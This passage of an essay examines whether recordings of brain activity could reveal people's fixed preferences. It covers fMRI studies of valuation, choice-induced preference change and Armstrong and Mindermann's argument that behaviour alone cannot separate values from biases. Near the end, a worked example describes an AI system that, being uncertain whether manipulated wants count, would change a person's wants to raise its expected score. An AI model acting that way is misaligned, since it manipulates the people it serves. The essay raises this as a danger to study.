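Brain activity differs with the question a person is answering, though the argument so far has assumed that it doesn't. In *Dissociable components of the reward circuit are involved in appraisal versus choice*, Shenhav and Karmarkar (2019) showed people sets of four products and asked them either to judge how much they liked the whole set or to pick their favourite. A group of regions including the ventral striatum and the upper part of the vmPFC tracked how much people liked the set, even when their task was to choose. A second group, including the lower part of the vmPFC, was much more active when they were choosing.

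The division isn't complete, because activity in the second group also rose with liking. Still, different parts of the vmPFC respond to different aspects of a decision, so "the vmPFC signal" is less precise than it sounds. The two questions also have different answers. How much people liked a set depended mostly on the average of its four items, and the best item added little. So a set with one superb product and three poor ones would tend to score below a set of four decent ones, even though a shopper who could take only one item would do better with the first set.

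Activity in the first group of regions also rose when people were surer of their judgment. Participants judged a set fastest when they liked it very much or very little, and activity was higher at both ends of the scale after controlling for how much they liked the set. A decoder that treated all of this activity as approval could overestimate how much a person likes something she is certain she dislikes.

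*fMRI evidence for procedural invariance underlying gambling preference reversals* (2014) applies the same approach to bets. Seventeen people in a scanner either chose between two possible wins or two possible losses, or said how much they would want for a winning gamble or pay to avoid a losing one. Both tasks used a network of frontal and parietal regions. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and part of the anterior cingulate were more active when people named a price, while several other regions, including the insula and the somatosensory cortex, were more active when they chose. The researchers suggest that people may have calculated their prices, while emotion influenced their choices.

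The title can mislead because the researchers use "biological procedural invariance" to mean that different procedures rely on different mechanisms. They support an explanation close to the one most psychologists give for reversals, and it counts against procedure invariance in the usual sense.

Their behavioural results make it harder to defend choice as the true measure of what people want. People's valuations stayed close to expected value, while their choices gave too much weight to either the odds or the amount. In Tversky and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, most reversals occurred because people set high prices on long shots. The emotional interpretation needs some caution, since the insula is active in many tasks and its activity doesn't prove a feeling. The study also had only seventeen participants. Even a larger study of this kind could show only that two processes produce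 the two answers, not which process a financial adviser, human or artificial, ought to follow.

There may be a way to label brain activity without choices or prices. Bucher, Yan and colleagues, in *Neurally Revealed Preference and Beliefs over Resolving Uncertainty*, propose to use the ventral striatum's response to surprise. Experiments suggest that this response reflects reward prediction error, the difference between the reward someone gets and the reward she expected. If a prize is worth v to her and she thinks she has a probability p of winning it, the error is

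- (1 − p)v if she wins, and
- −pv if she loses.

An error of 10 after a win might mean that the prize is worth 20 and she expected to win it half the time, or that it is worth 40 and she expected to win it three-quarters of the time. Measuring the error after a loss as well would separate the two cases, because the sizes of the two errors add up to the prize's value. In principle, this would give that value in the signal's own units without asking her to rank or price anything.

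In 2022, Bucher and colleagues had behavioural results from a pilot with 55 people, and the brain scans were still under way. They planned to check whether the preferences they inferred from the striatum were consistent with those revealed by people's behaviour. This is a sensible test of the theory, but it makes behaviour the standard again. If the two disagreed, the researchers would have to decide whether they had misread the signal or whether the behaviour was a poor guide to what people valued.

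### Real and imagined stakes

Labels also depend on whether people expect their answers to have consequences. Kang and Camerer (2013), in *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap*, asked 27 people to bid up to $4 to avoid eating foods such as pigs' feet, canned oyster and a large dollop of wasabi. In the first round they only imagined the consequences. In the second, the researchers picked one food at random, and anyone whose bid fell below a randomly drawn price had to eat two or three spoonfuls of it.

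People bid more when the threat was real. Real decisions also came with more activity in the striatum and medial prefrontal cortex, and a different pattern in the insula and amygdala, areas associated with disgust and fear. Kang and Camerer's explanation is that people who are not feeling disgusted underestimate how much disgust will matter to them. The imaginary round always came first, so the order may explain some of the difference. By contrast, people usually say they would pay more for attractive goods than they actually do.

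A decoder trained on imaginary bids would therefore tend to underestimate how much people want to avoid an unpleasant food and overestimate what they would pay for a pleasant one. However, *Hypothetical and Real Choice Differentially Activate Common Valuation Areas* reports that activity in the orbitofrontal cortex and ventral striatum tracked the worth of consumer goods in both real and imaginary purchases, though not equally strongly. A developer could perhaps correct for the difference in strength if she had some real decisions to calibrate against.

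Moral decisions seem harder to correct. In *Differential neural circuitry and self-interest in real vs hypothetical moral decisions*, people could earn money or protect another person from an electric shock. Real and imagined decisions shared a network linked to concern for others, but the imagined ones also drew on regions used for imagination, and the real ones on the amygdala and anterior cingulate. Kang and Camerer cite related work in which people gave up less money to prevent real shocks than they had said they would. It isn't obvious which decision to train on, because the real one shows what someone will do when money is at stake, while the imagined one may be closer to what she thinks she should do. For most moral questions, a developer could use only imagined decisions as labels, because staging real ones would be impractical or wrong.

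## Snack choices that change the value of the snacks

A developer who trains a decoder on the prices people state assumes that those prices will still hold when they next make a choice. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* (Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption on people who chose repeatedly among the same 60 snacks. The values that best explained their choices drifted within a single session, and vmPFC activity matched these drifting values better than it matched the prices people had stated beforehand.

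### One price and 210 choices

The data came from an experiment first reported in *The hippocampus supports deliberation during value-based decisions*. Thirty people used a slider to say how much they would pay for each snack, from $0 to $3, and could then revise each price. Next they lay in a scanner and chose between two snacks 210 times, with up to three seconds for each choice and every snack appearing seven times. At the end, they got to eat the snack they had picked in one randomly selected choice, so they had a reason to pick what they wanted.

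Participants chose the snack they had priced higher only 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The usual explanation is that people have a value for each snack in memory but recall it imperfectly. Zylberberg and colleagues suspected that the values themselves had changed.

They first predicted each choice from the person's stated prices, and separately from snack values inferred only from that person's choices in other pairs. The other choices predicted better for 26 of the 30 people. When the researchers simulated people whose true values matched their stated prices, the prices predicted better, so the method does not automatically favour choices.

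This shows that the stated prices were not quite the values people used when choosing, but those values could still have been fixed. Better evidence that the values changed comes from 60 pairs of snacks that each person saw twice. People were more likely to make the same choice both times when the pair reappeared sooner. If each snack had a fixed value and every choice added fresh noise, the delay should have made no difference. But people might have remembered a recent choice and repeated it to save effort, so this result needs support from other tests.

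### Updating the value after each choice

Zylberberg and colleagues tracked the changes with an algorithm they call Reval. It works like this:

1. Give each snack a starting value equal to its stated price.
2. Predict the next choice from the current values of the two snacks, using a logistic formula much like the Bradley–Terry model.
3. Once the person has chosen, add a fixed amount, δ, to the value of the snack she took and subtract δ from the value of the other.
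4. Continue to the last choice, then repeat the whole process with different amounts and keep the δ that best predicts her choices.

The average δ was about $0.18. Suppose a woman prices crisps at $1.50, chocolate at $1.60 and nuts at $1.80, and then makes three choices:

| | Crisps | Chocolate | Nuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated price | $1.50 | $1.60 | $1.80 |
| After she takes crisps over chocolate | $1.68 | $1.42 | $1.80 |
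| After she takes crisps over nuts | $1.86 | $1.42 | $1.62 |
| After she takes nuts over chocolate | $1.86 | $1.24 | $1.80 |

Crisps went from her lowest-ranked snack to her highest. By her stated prices, her first two choices were mistakes and she should choose chocolate over crisps if offered both again, but Reval predicts that she will choose the crisps.

The updated values predicted people's choices better than the stated prices did. When the researchers put both into the same formula, the stated prices did not significantly improve the predictions. The algorithm estimated a δ close to zero for simulated people with fixed values, so it does not find drift in everyone.

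Response times provide a more independent check, because Reval does not use them. People usually take longer to choose between things they value about equally. In the example, the stated prices of crisps and chocolate are 10 cents apart, which suggests a slow decision, but their final updated values are 62 cents apart, which suggests a quick one. Across the experiment, the updated values separated slow decisions from fast ones better than the stated prices did.

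The brain scans gave a similar result. Activity in the vmPFC rose with the updated value of the chosen snack, even after the analysis controlled for its stated price. After correction for testing the whole brain, vmPFC activity was significantly related to the updated value but not to the stated price on its own.

A snack's updated value is its stated price plus δ for every time the person has taken it and minus δ for every time they have turned it down. At a reviewer's suggestion, Zylberberg and colleagues tested whether vmPFC activity was related to the net count alone, meaning times taken minus times turned down. The relationship was not significant after the correction. The activity seems to follow the whole updated value, although a null result from 30 people cannot rule out a separate effect of the count.

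### Were the values fixed but badly reported?

Psychologists have argued since the 1950s that choosing something makes people like it more. In the standard experiment, people rate some items, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tends to go up and the rejected item's rating tends to go down. The traditional explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having turned down something good, which people reduce by deciding that it wasn't so good.

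In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen pointed out that the ratings would move apart in this way even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose a man rates two posters 7 out of 10, but his real liking is 7.4 for one and 6.6 for the other. He will probably choose the first. When he rates them again, the first will probably score higher, because he liked it more all along. His choice is evidence of which way his first ratings were wrong.

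They demonstrated the problem with 80 students, who ranked 15 art prints twice and chose between the two prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half chose before the second ranking, and their chosen and rejected prints moved apart by 2.20 places on average. The other half chose after the second ranking, so their choice could not have affected it, but the prints they later chose and rejected had already moved apart by 1.75 places. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

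Chen and Risen also offered a mathematical proof. Alós-Ferrer and Shi show in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that the proof is incorrect as stated, though it can be repaired in a particular case. The students' rankings are evidence of the problem whether or not the theorem holds.

Choosing does appear to have some effect of its own. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) pooled four results from studies that had dealt with the problem and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier review of conventional studies. A later meta-analysis, *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman), also concludes that the effect is real.

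*Do Decisions Shape Preference?* describes perhaps the neatest experiment, in which people chose blindly between holiday destinations. As Izuma and Murayama explain, the screen showed only nonsense letters for two thousandths of a second, so existing preferences could not have guided anyone's choice. People still gave higher ratings afterwards to the destinations they thought they had picked, but their ratings did not change when a computer chose for them.

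The snack experiment is open to the same objection as the older studies. If each snack's value to a person were fixed but the person had reported it inaccurately, each choice would add a little information about the true value, and Reval's predictions would improve even if that value never drifted.

Zylberberg and colleagues tested this by running Reval backwards, from the last choice to the first. It predicted choices less well than when it ran forwards. If the values were fixed, the direction should not matter, because the choices would provide the same information in either order. The difference makes sense if values drift, because people stated their prices just before the first choice, so those prices are a better starting point for the early choices than for the late ones.

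Even when run backwards, Reval did better than the stated prices. The researchers show that drift could also produce this result, but they accept that errors in the original prices may have contributed. People may well have both reported their values imperfectly and changed them.

Running Reval forwards also worked better than running it backwards on a second set of snack choices, collected by Folke and colleagues. On a third set, by Sepulveda and colleagues, the direction made no significant difference. The 31 people in that experiment had switched every 40 choices between picking the snack they liked more and picking the one they liked less, and Zylberberg and colleagues suspect that the switching disturbed the pattern. Two of the three experiments therefore support drift over fixed values, and all three involved snacks.

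### A state of mind that outlasts a choice

Zylberberg and colleagues describe how people decide with an evidence-accumulation model, and they think the drift may come from that process. The drift therefore does not necessarily mean that choosing a snack makes people value it more.

In models of this kind, a person looking at two snacks gets a rapid series of rough impressions of how good each one is. She keeps a running total of the differences between them, and answers when the total reaches a threshold on one side or the other. If she values the snacks about equally, the total wanders for a while before reaching a threshold, so she takes longer and is less consistent. In simplified form, her impression of a snack at time t is

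v + e(t),

where v is a fixed average and e(t) is an error. The standard model makes every error independent of the last, as if she rolled a die for each impression. Taking more impressions then averages the errors out, which is why it helps to think for longer.

Zylberberg and colleagues doubt that errors about food are independent. Someone who sees French fries may realise that she wants something salty, and the craving may affect her next several choices. In their version of the model, each impression of a snack resembles the one before, and when the snack comes up again, the impressions resume where they left off. In the model that best fitted people's choices and response times, impressions one second apart had a correlation of about 0.11. With a correlation that low, further thought is useful, though some of the error carries over.

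In this model, choosing a snack does not raise its value. People tend to take a snack when its current value is high, and the value is often still high the next time they see it. Reval records this as a gain in value. When the researchers ran Reval on choices simulated by the model, they got a positive δ for every participant and better predictions forwards than backwards, as in the real data.

The paper presents the model as a proof of principle, since other mechanisms could produce the same pattern. But the model does show that a choice can appear to change a snack's value when the cause is a mood or craving that was there before the choice.

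### Hard decisions

People may also work out a preference while trying to break a tie. In *Hard Decisions Shape the Neural Coding of Preferences*, Voigt, Murawski and colleagues asked people to price 292 snacks, choose between pairs they had priced almost identically, and then price all the snacks again. To address Chen and Risen's objection, they offered half the pairs only after the second pricing. They could use data from only 22 of their 30 participants, mainly because five arrived too late to finish the scans.

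The prices of chosen snacks went up and those of rejected snacks went down, compared with prices in the pairs that had been kept back. This happened only for choices that people later remembered with certainty, about a third of the total. Easy choices, between snacks with very different prices, did not have this effect.

The scans suggest that the change began while people were still deciding. Activity in the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the precuneus during hard choices predicted how much people would later change their prices. The researchers found no such relationship in the pairs they had kept back. *Where do our preferences come from?* (Voigt, 2022) proposes more generally that people break a tie between equally attractive options by gathering new information about them and revising their values as they do so.

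Eye movements offer weaker support. People looked slightly longer at the snack they ended up choosing, and the longer they looked at it compared with the other one, the higher the price they later gave it. Voigt and colleagues take this to suggest that looking helps people form the new value. But evidence in *Behavioral Signatures of Post-Decisional Attention in Preferential Choice* suggests that the link between looking and choosing arises largely after people have made up their minds. Voigt and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate making a choice from changing a preference, and that the prices people gave may have missed small differences in value that already existed.

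If they are right about ties, a perfect scan taken just before a hard choice would show two snacks with the same value. The person would end up preferring one, but the scan could not have detected that preference because she had not formed it yet.

### What a better recording would have captured

A perfect recording of the value signal in the woman who chose the crisps might show crisps at $1.50, then $1.68, then $1.86, and each reading would be correct at the time. A better scanner would follow these changes more closely and might reveal the craving behind them, which would help predict her next choice. But the recording would show her constructing the value without revealing a fixed one behind it, so a developer who wanted to know what crisps are worth to her would still have to decide which reading to use or how to average them.

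The researchers assumed the fixed value, v, in the evidence-accumulation model and set it according to the stated price. A defender of stored preferences could fairly interpret the craving in this model as slow-moving noise around v, but data from one session can't show whether her value would return to that level over the following weeks.

The defender would also have to say why the craving counts as noise. If the woman is about to eat a snack, her craving for salt is presumably part of what she wants, but an AI system ordering her groceries for the month should probably give it little weight, even though the recording would be the same in both cases.

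*The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior* (Kurtz-David, Persitz and colleagues, 2019) attributes inconsistency to more ordinary noise. The researchers scanned 33 people who each made 108 choices about how to divide tokens between two accounts, knowing that only one account, picked at random, would pay out. Nobody was perfectly consistent, but the median person's choices contained 59 contradictions, compared with more than 4,500 for simulated people who chose at random. Activity in the vmPFC rose with the value of the chosen option and with how badly the choice conflicted with the person's other choices. The researchers conclude that much of the inconsistency comes from random variation in the brain's calculation of value. If so, a recording from that region would include the noise, even at higher bandwidth.

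Random noise of that kind averages out over many recordings, but the effect of a lasting state of mind does not, at least within one sitting. Suppose the errors in a woman's answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20, and any two errors from the same sitting have a correlation of 0.25. The average will be off by about 10 points (20 × √0.25), however many answers she gives. Asking her again on other days would help more, and that requires more time with her but no more bandwidth.

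Developers could have tracked the drift in the snack experiment without a scanner. Reval used only the stated prices and 210 button presses, and the scans served as a check on its results.

Food may make values look less stable than they usually are, because hunger and cravings can change within an hour. Participants in the snack study also didn't eat anything between choices. A reviewer of the study noted that outside the laboratory, people often want less of something they have just had. In that case, a snack's value would fall after someone chose it instead of rising.

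It is also unclear how long such changes last. *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?* reports that people's ratings of holiday destinations still showed the effect of their choices two and a half to three years later. Izuma and Murayama are not convinced, because the comparison choices were made three years after the original ones, when people may have been choosing more or less carefully than they did the first time.

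## What a complete record of a brain would leave undecided

The scans in the snack experiments were coarse and covered a single session, so a defender of the bandwidth claim could blame the scanner. Suppose instead that a device records every cell in a woman's brain. Even if developers could predict from the recording what she would do or say in any situation, including her answer to every question under every wording, they would still have to work out what she wants.

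Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that complete knowledge of someone's behaviour is not enough to infer their preferences. Their theorem covers only behaviour, so extending it to the workings of the brain takes a separate argument.

### Splitting behaviour into goals and planning

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person using three objects. Her policy, π, lists the action she takes in every situation. Her reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1 for how much she wants it. Her planner, p, is whatever turns her rewards into actions, biases and mistakes included. A planner and a reward function fit her behaviour if

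p(R) = π.

A situation can include her whole history, so π covers moods, habits and the order of questions. On the constructed view, her answer is A = f(M, c), and π gives that answer for every state of mind M and every elicitation procedure c.

An observer knows π and has to find R. But for any π and any R, some planner makes the equation true. The proof, which Armstrong and Mindermann call trivial, uses the planner that produces π regardless of the reward.

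A small example shows how little the behaviour rules out. A woman can have cake or fruit in two situations. At a café, with the cake in front of her, she takes the cake. When she orders groceries online, she picks the fruit. Suppose that is all she ever does. Each of these explanations fits:

| Explanation | Café rewards (cake, fruit) | Grocery rewards (cake, fruit) | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|---|
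| She wants nothing | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Takes cake at the café and fruit online, whatever the rewards |
| She wants whatever she does | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Always takes the higher reward |
| She wants to avoid whatever she does | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Always takes the lower reward |
| She wants fruit but gives in to cake she can see | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | Takes the lower reward at the café and the higher one online |
| She wants to avoid fruit but orders it by mistake | 0, −1 | 0, −1 | Takes the higher reward at the café and the lower one online |

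In the fourth row, for example, fruit is worth 1 and cake 0 in both places. The planner takes the lower reward at the café, which is the cake, and the higher reward online, which is the fruit.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the explanations in the top three rows degenerate and write them as (p_π, 0), (p_g, R_π) and (−p_g, −R_π). Here p_π ignores rewards, p_g greedily takes the highest immediate reward, and R_π gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. None of the three describes a recognisable human being. Most people would pick the fourth row, because they know that cake is tempting and that people often regret giving in to it.

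Asking her what she wants would not settle the question, because π already includes everything she would say. If she says she wishes she had taken the fruit, her statement is one of the actions in π, and someone who believes that she wants whatever she does can claim that she wanted to say it.

The ambiguity matters once an AI system acts on its conclusions. Suppose a system chooses her food once in each situation. If it serves fruit both times and she values cake at 1 and fruit at −1, it loses 2 points each time, or 4 in total, which is the worst possible result. Serving cake both times would be just as bad if her values were reversed. Tossing a coin each time limits the average total loss to 2 points, whichever food she prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues which implies that a system with no information about the reward can't guarantee a loss smaller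 than half the worst possible loss.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces the woman's behaviour is a billion bits long. If a planner and a reward function fit her, applying the planner to the reward function also reproduces her behaviour. If the code for that step takes at most 100 bits, no explanation that fits her can be shorter than a billion bits minus 100. A short instruction, such as "give 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else", can turn the billion-bit program into a degenerate explanation. If that instruction also takes at most 100 bits, the degenerate explanations are at most a billion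 bits plus 100, which is within 200 bits of the simplest possible explanation.

Simplicity is equally unhelpful for distinguishing a person's values from their exact opposite. If a planner p and a reward R fit her, so do −R and a planner that acts on the negative of whatever reward it is given. Reversing both signs takes only a short instruction, so the two explanations are about equally complex. The bottom two rows of the table are such a pair.

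A reviewer of the conference submission of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) thought the argument about simplicity was its real contribution, because Everitt and colleagues had already proved something very similar to the rest. But the reviewer also complained that the argument's allowance for short instructions, 100 bits in the example, might be large. This objection is serious because a common way of applying Occam's razor halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so a difference of 200 bits would overwhelmingly favor the shorter explanation.

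Simplicity would favour a degenerate explanation over a sensible one only if the sensible one is more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is, but offer this only as a conjecture. A sensible explanation has to specify how biased the woman is in every situation, including how much an irrelevant number changes what she would pay for chocolate and why the effect is weaker for wine. It also depends on judgments about rationality, which vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument.

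But a long explanation can still be the shortest one available. If the woman's brain contains goals and something that plans around them, the shortest program for her behaviour may have to include both. A degenerate explanation would then be slightly longer, because it adds an instruction to that program. Nobody has ruled this out. Even so, the version with both signs reversed would be only a few bits longer, and so small a difference is weak evidence of whether she loves fruit or hates it.

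The result also depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible explanation, which would make that explanation the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that basic operations, like reversing a sign or finding the largest number in a list, have short programs. A less contrived language with short names for ordinary human wants might lead Occam's razor to the sensible explanation, but only because its designers had put in what they knew about people. Measuring a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem.

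### From behaviour to the inside of the brain

Two people could behave identically and have different brains, so a recording of the brain could contain information about values that behaviour lacks. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but he is betting as though he has the only hand that beats it. She calls, matching his bet so that they compare cards. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that she will probably lose.

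If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code and see whether it estimates her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it calls when those chances are good or bad. That would settle the question only if the variables in the code meant what their names suggest, and the cells in a brain have no names to indicate what they represent.

In a comment on Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, Steven Byrnes asked whether a complete and perfect model of the human brain would help. He guessed that Armstrong would say no, unless we also had a function that takes a snapshot of the brain and returns its beliefs, preferences and biases. Armstrong's answer was to distinguish three levels of access:

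- **Black-box access:** we know what the system does in every situation.
- **White-box access:** we also know the steps by which it does so, but they carry no labels.
- **Structured white-box access:** we also know which parts are beliefs, which are preferences and which select actions.

A complete brain recording, together with an understanding of how the cells affect one another, would give white-box access to the mechanism behind a person's behaviour. This would help, because many different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. But it wouldn't show which parts of the mechanism to label as beliefs, preferences or action selection, and Armstrong argues that people could label the same mechanism in many ways. They could swap "belief" and "preference", or call nearly the whole brain an action selector and leave almost nothing for preferences. He thinks simplicity is a good guide to the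 mechanism behind some behaviour, but not to the labels.

This is an informal argument rather than a proof, and it doesn't imply that recordings are useless. Armstrong thinks access to the brain would make the task easier, because we could identify one part as a pleasure centre and another as involved in memory, and would then need fewer assumptions about the rest. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* lists looking inside people's brains as one way around the theorem.

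Developers could add rules about how the labels should behave. Armstrong suggests, for example, that preferences should change much more slowly than beliefs. This would rule out many absurd labellings, but it would fit awkwardly with the snack experiment, where a craving could change what someone chose within the hour. A strict version of the rule would not count that craving as a preference.

Mixing up people's beliefs and preferences is already a practical problem in RLHF. According to *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), people may judge an agent's actions by what they believe it can do. An annotator who prefers the longer of two routes may like long routes or doubt that the agent can manage the short one.

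### Whether preferences are in the brain at all

Byrnes had a deeper doubt about Armstrong's scheme, which seems to assume that preferences are a part of the system waiting for a label. Perhaps the brain contains quantities a, b, c and d, and

preferences = f(a, b, c, d),

where only the people looking at the brain ever calculate f. A table's centre of gravity is like this, since no atom in the table stores it. But physicists agree on how to calculate a centre of gravity, and nobody has an agreed formula for preferences. Armstrong accepted that preferences are a way of interpreting a system, and that people interpret one another like this too.

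*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* compares this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we treat something as an agent with beliefs and desires in order to predict it. We can test that kind of interpretation by checking its predictions. But predictions can't tell us which preferences to satisfy when several explanations all fit a complete record. A predictor with unlimited knowledge would not even need the idea of a preference because, as a commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* points out, it could calculate which button someone will press from physics alone.

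*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* argues that values appear only in descriptions of people that are more abstract than biology but less abstract than population statistics. It concludes that developers who reward a model purely for accurate prediction would push it towards finer detail, where nothing corresponds to a value. A critic in the comments replied that people's brains also encode things differently from one another, yet an honest traveller can learn the values of people in another country. The critic seems right about everyday values, but the traveller starts with a human idea of what a value is, which a system trained only to predict cells might not have.

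A record of the brain alone may also leave out part of what a preference is about. The commenter on the metaethics talk gives the example of a thermostat whose metal spring opens and closes a switch as the temperature changes. We can't tell whether it is supposed to warm or cool the room until we know whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. June Ku, who gave the talk, replied that a mind can refer to outside things through its own reasoning about what causes its sensations. Even if she is wrong, developers could simply record the woman's surroundings as well.

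### A complete recording of a preference reversal

Some gamblers chose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the long shot. A complete recording of one of them, making every choice and setting every price, would fit at least three readings:

- **Her choices are right.** She prefers the safer bet, and the size of the prize misleads her when she sets prices.
- **Her prices are right.** She prefers the long shot, and she is too cautious when she has to choose.
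- **Her preference depends on the task.** Choosing and pricing are different situations, and she makes no mistake in either.

Suppose the recording shows her attention moving to the prize money as she sets a price. Two people could agree about what every cell did and still disagree about what this shift means. Someone who trusts her choices would say the shift biases her price, while someone who trusts her prices would say she is finally giving the prize the attention it deserves.

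The bets have the same structure as the example of the cake and the fruit, with choosing in place of the café and pricing in place of the grocery order. Reversing the signs in the reading that trusts her choices gives the reading that trusts her prices, so simplicity can't decide between them. Most people would still say the choice in the café was the mistake, because they share an idea of temptation. They share no such idea about bets, and the student who held out against Lichtenstein would not give up either of his answers.

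Probability theory shows what the recording contributes. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that she prefers either bet, and set aside the reading on which her preference depends on the task. Suppose we also think that 9% of people who prefer the safer bet misprice in this way, and that 1% of people who prefer the long shot choose wrongly in this way. After seeing her reversal, the probability that she prefers the safer bet is

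0.09 / (0.09 + 0.01) = 90%.

If we had swapped the two error rates, the same recording would have given 10%. The conclusion depends entirely on our assumptions about which mistakes people make. More detail about her brain changes that conclusion only if we already have a view about which details indicate a mistake.

The idea that her preference depends on the task is a limited version of the idea that she wants whatever she does. This is reasonable for a pair of bets, but applying it to everything would mean that people never make mistakes. An AI system that relied on it could imitate people but not help them do better. This is why the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls the model of human error "the main affair". In what he calls the easy goal inference problem, we have unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any series of observations, and we have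 to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He thinks this problem is still wide open, and he suspects that progress in cognitive science is more likely to show that the question was badly defined than to answer it.

A similar ambiguity affects what an AI system may do to people. If an advert persuades someone to buy a product, the record fits both the view that she came to want it and the view that the advert manipulated her. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even a little uncertainty here could be dangerous. Suppose a system assigns a 90% probability to the view that her original values still count after it has changed her, and 10% to the view that her new wants count instead. If it leaves her alone, the outcome scores 50 on either view. If it makes her want something easy to provide, the outcome scores 100 by her new wants and 45 by her original values. The expected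 score for changing her is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 45 = 50.5, which is higher than 50, so the system would change her.

### How many assumptions it would take

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that developers need normative assumptions about which behaviour expresses values and which is error. Observation alone cannot provide these. Hume similarly argued that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. People routinely judge one another's wants and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share many normative assumptions.

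Even researchers who imagine having a complete record add assumptions of this kind. Ku proposes starting with unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the adult brains in it, then searching for a decision-making procedure that matches the brain's causal structure, summarises its behaviour compactly and "maximises charity", which in philosophy means interpreting people as reasonably as possible. Oesterheld (2016) extracts goals from a physical model of the world using Bayes' theorem, which needs a starting probability for each possible goal.

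It matters how many assumptions are needed, and in Armstrong's optimistic scenario a few are enough. Developers label a few examples, such as "the influence of an irrelevant number on a price is a bias", and an AI system generalises from them. It can then make sense of psychology papers, encyclopaedias and novels, which contain much more about what people want and how they go wrong. Developers have since trained language models on this kind of material, and the models can distinguish textbook biases from preferences much as people do. This makes the optimistic scenario seem more plausible than it did in 2020, at least for cases on which people agree.

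In the pessimistic scenario, the brain uses the same machinery for preferences and biases, so a few examples aren't enough to tell them apart. Armstrong notes that moral concern about purity borrows some of the machinery of disgust. A device that detected disgust could therefore be picking up a moral conviction or a reaction the person would rather ignore. *Three anchorings* describes three cases in which people price chocolates differently because of one detail. The difference is clearly a bias in one case, clearly a preference in another, and debatable in the third. More intelligence would not help a system settle the debatable case if people have no settled answer.

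Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong's post, proposed comparing what people do with what they approve of. Their preferences should affect both in the same way, while many biases affect only one, so the differences would help to reveal the biases. For instance, people often approve of saving more than they do save. The comparison could reduce the number of assumptions needed, though Martin expects some explicit labels would still be necessary. In a preference reversal, it shows that choosing and pricing disagree but not which one is biased.

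Someone also has to supply the labels. *Normative assumptions* considers using a database of known lies to train a system to discount lies, and objects that this is "just asking humans again". The people who label the examples are also answering questions, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions can change how people assess their own values.

Later work has looked for situations in which behaviour is more informative. *Uncertain decisions facilitate better preference learning* studies decisions made under uncertainty. For example, suppose a doctor treats patients whenever the chance of infection is above 10%. At exactly 10%, treating and not treating must seem equally bad to her, so she apparently considers a missed infection nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. This is more precise than anything we could learn from a doctor who always knows the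 diagnosis. But the ratio is right only if the 10% threshold reflects her values rather than, say, a habit of overestimating small risks. And if she used one threshold when treating patients and another when writing guidelines for colleagues, an observer would still have to choose between two ratios.

### Specifying the process that forms values

The strongest reply a defender of the bandwidth claim could give is that perhaps developers should specify the process that produces values, rather than a list of values. This reply works even if people construct their preferences. A complete recording would give developers both M, the woman's state of mind, and f, the process that turns it into answers, so they could run the process whenever they needed an answer.

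One version starts with the brain's innate reward machinery, the circuits behind pleasure, pain, disgust and learning. These are probably much simpler than adult values and similar from person to person, so they might be easier to specify. But the same circuits produce different values in people with different upbringings. Someone who gave an AI system a copy of the circuits would have to choose its upbringing, and someone who used them to simulate a particular woman's future values would have to choose her future experiences. In the experiments on stable preferences, even the rules of an auction affected the price people came to ask for a mug.

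Treating the circuits as the goal would be worse, because people can stimulate them with drugs they wish they had never tried. Christiano remarks that if there is a principled answer to what the human brain is optimising, it is probably something like reproductive success, which is not the answer anyone is looking for.

The other version lets the person think. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) is an early, precise proposal of this kind. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for telling an AI system how to find out what is good instead of telling it directly. The proposal describes a person in a simulated environment with a powerful computer and a very long time to think, and the AI system tries to satisfy whatever standard she would eventually settle on. The system doesn't have to run the simulation if it can reason about the likely result.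 Christiano did not consider this an adequate solution, but he thought it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences.

*Indirect decision theory* expresses the idea as a formula. The value U(w) of a possible world w is how good I would judge w to be after an idealised process of reflection. Since there are many such processes, it is clearer to write

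U_c(w) = how good I would judge w to be after reflecting in way c.

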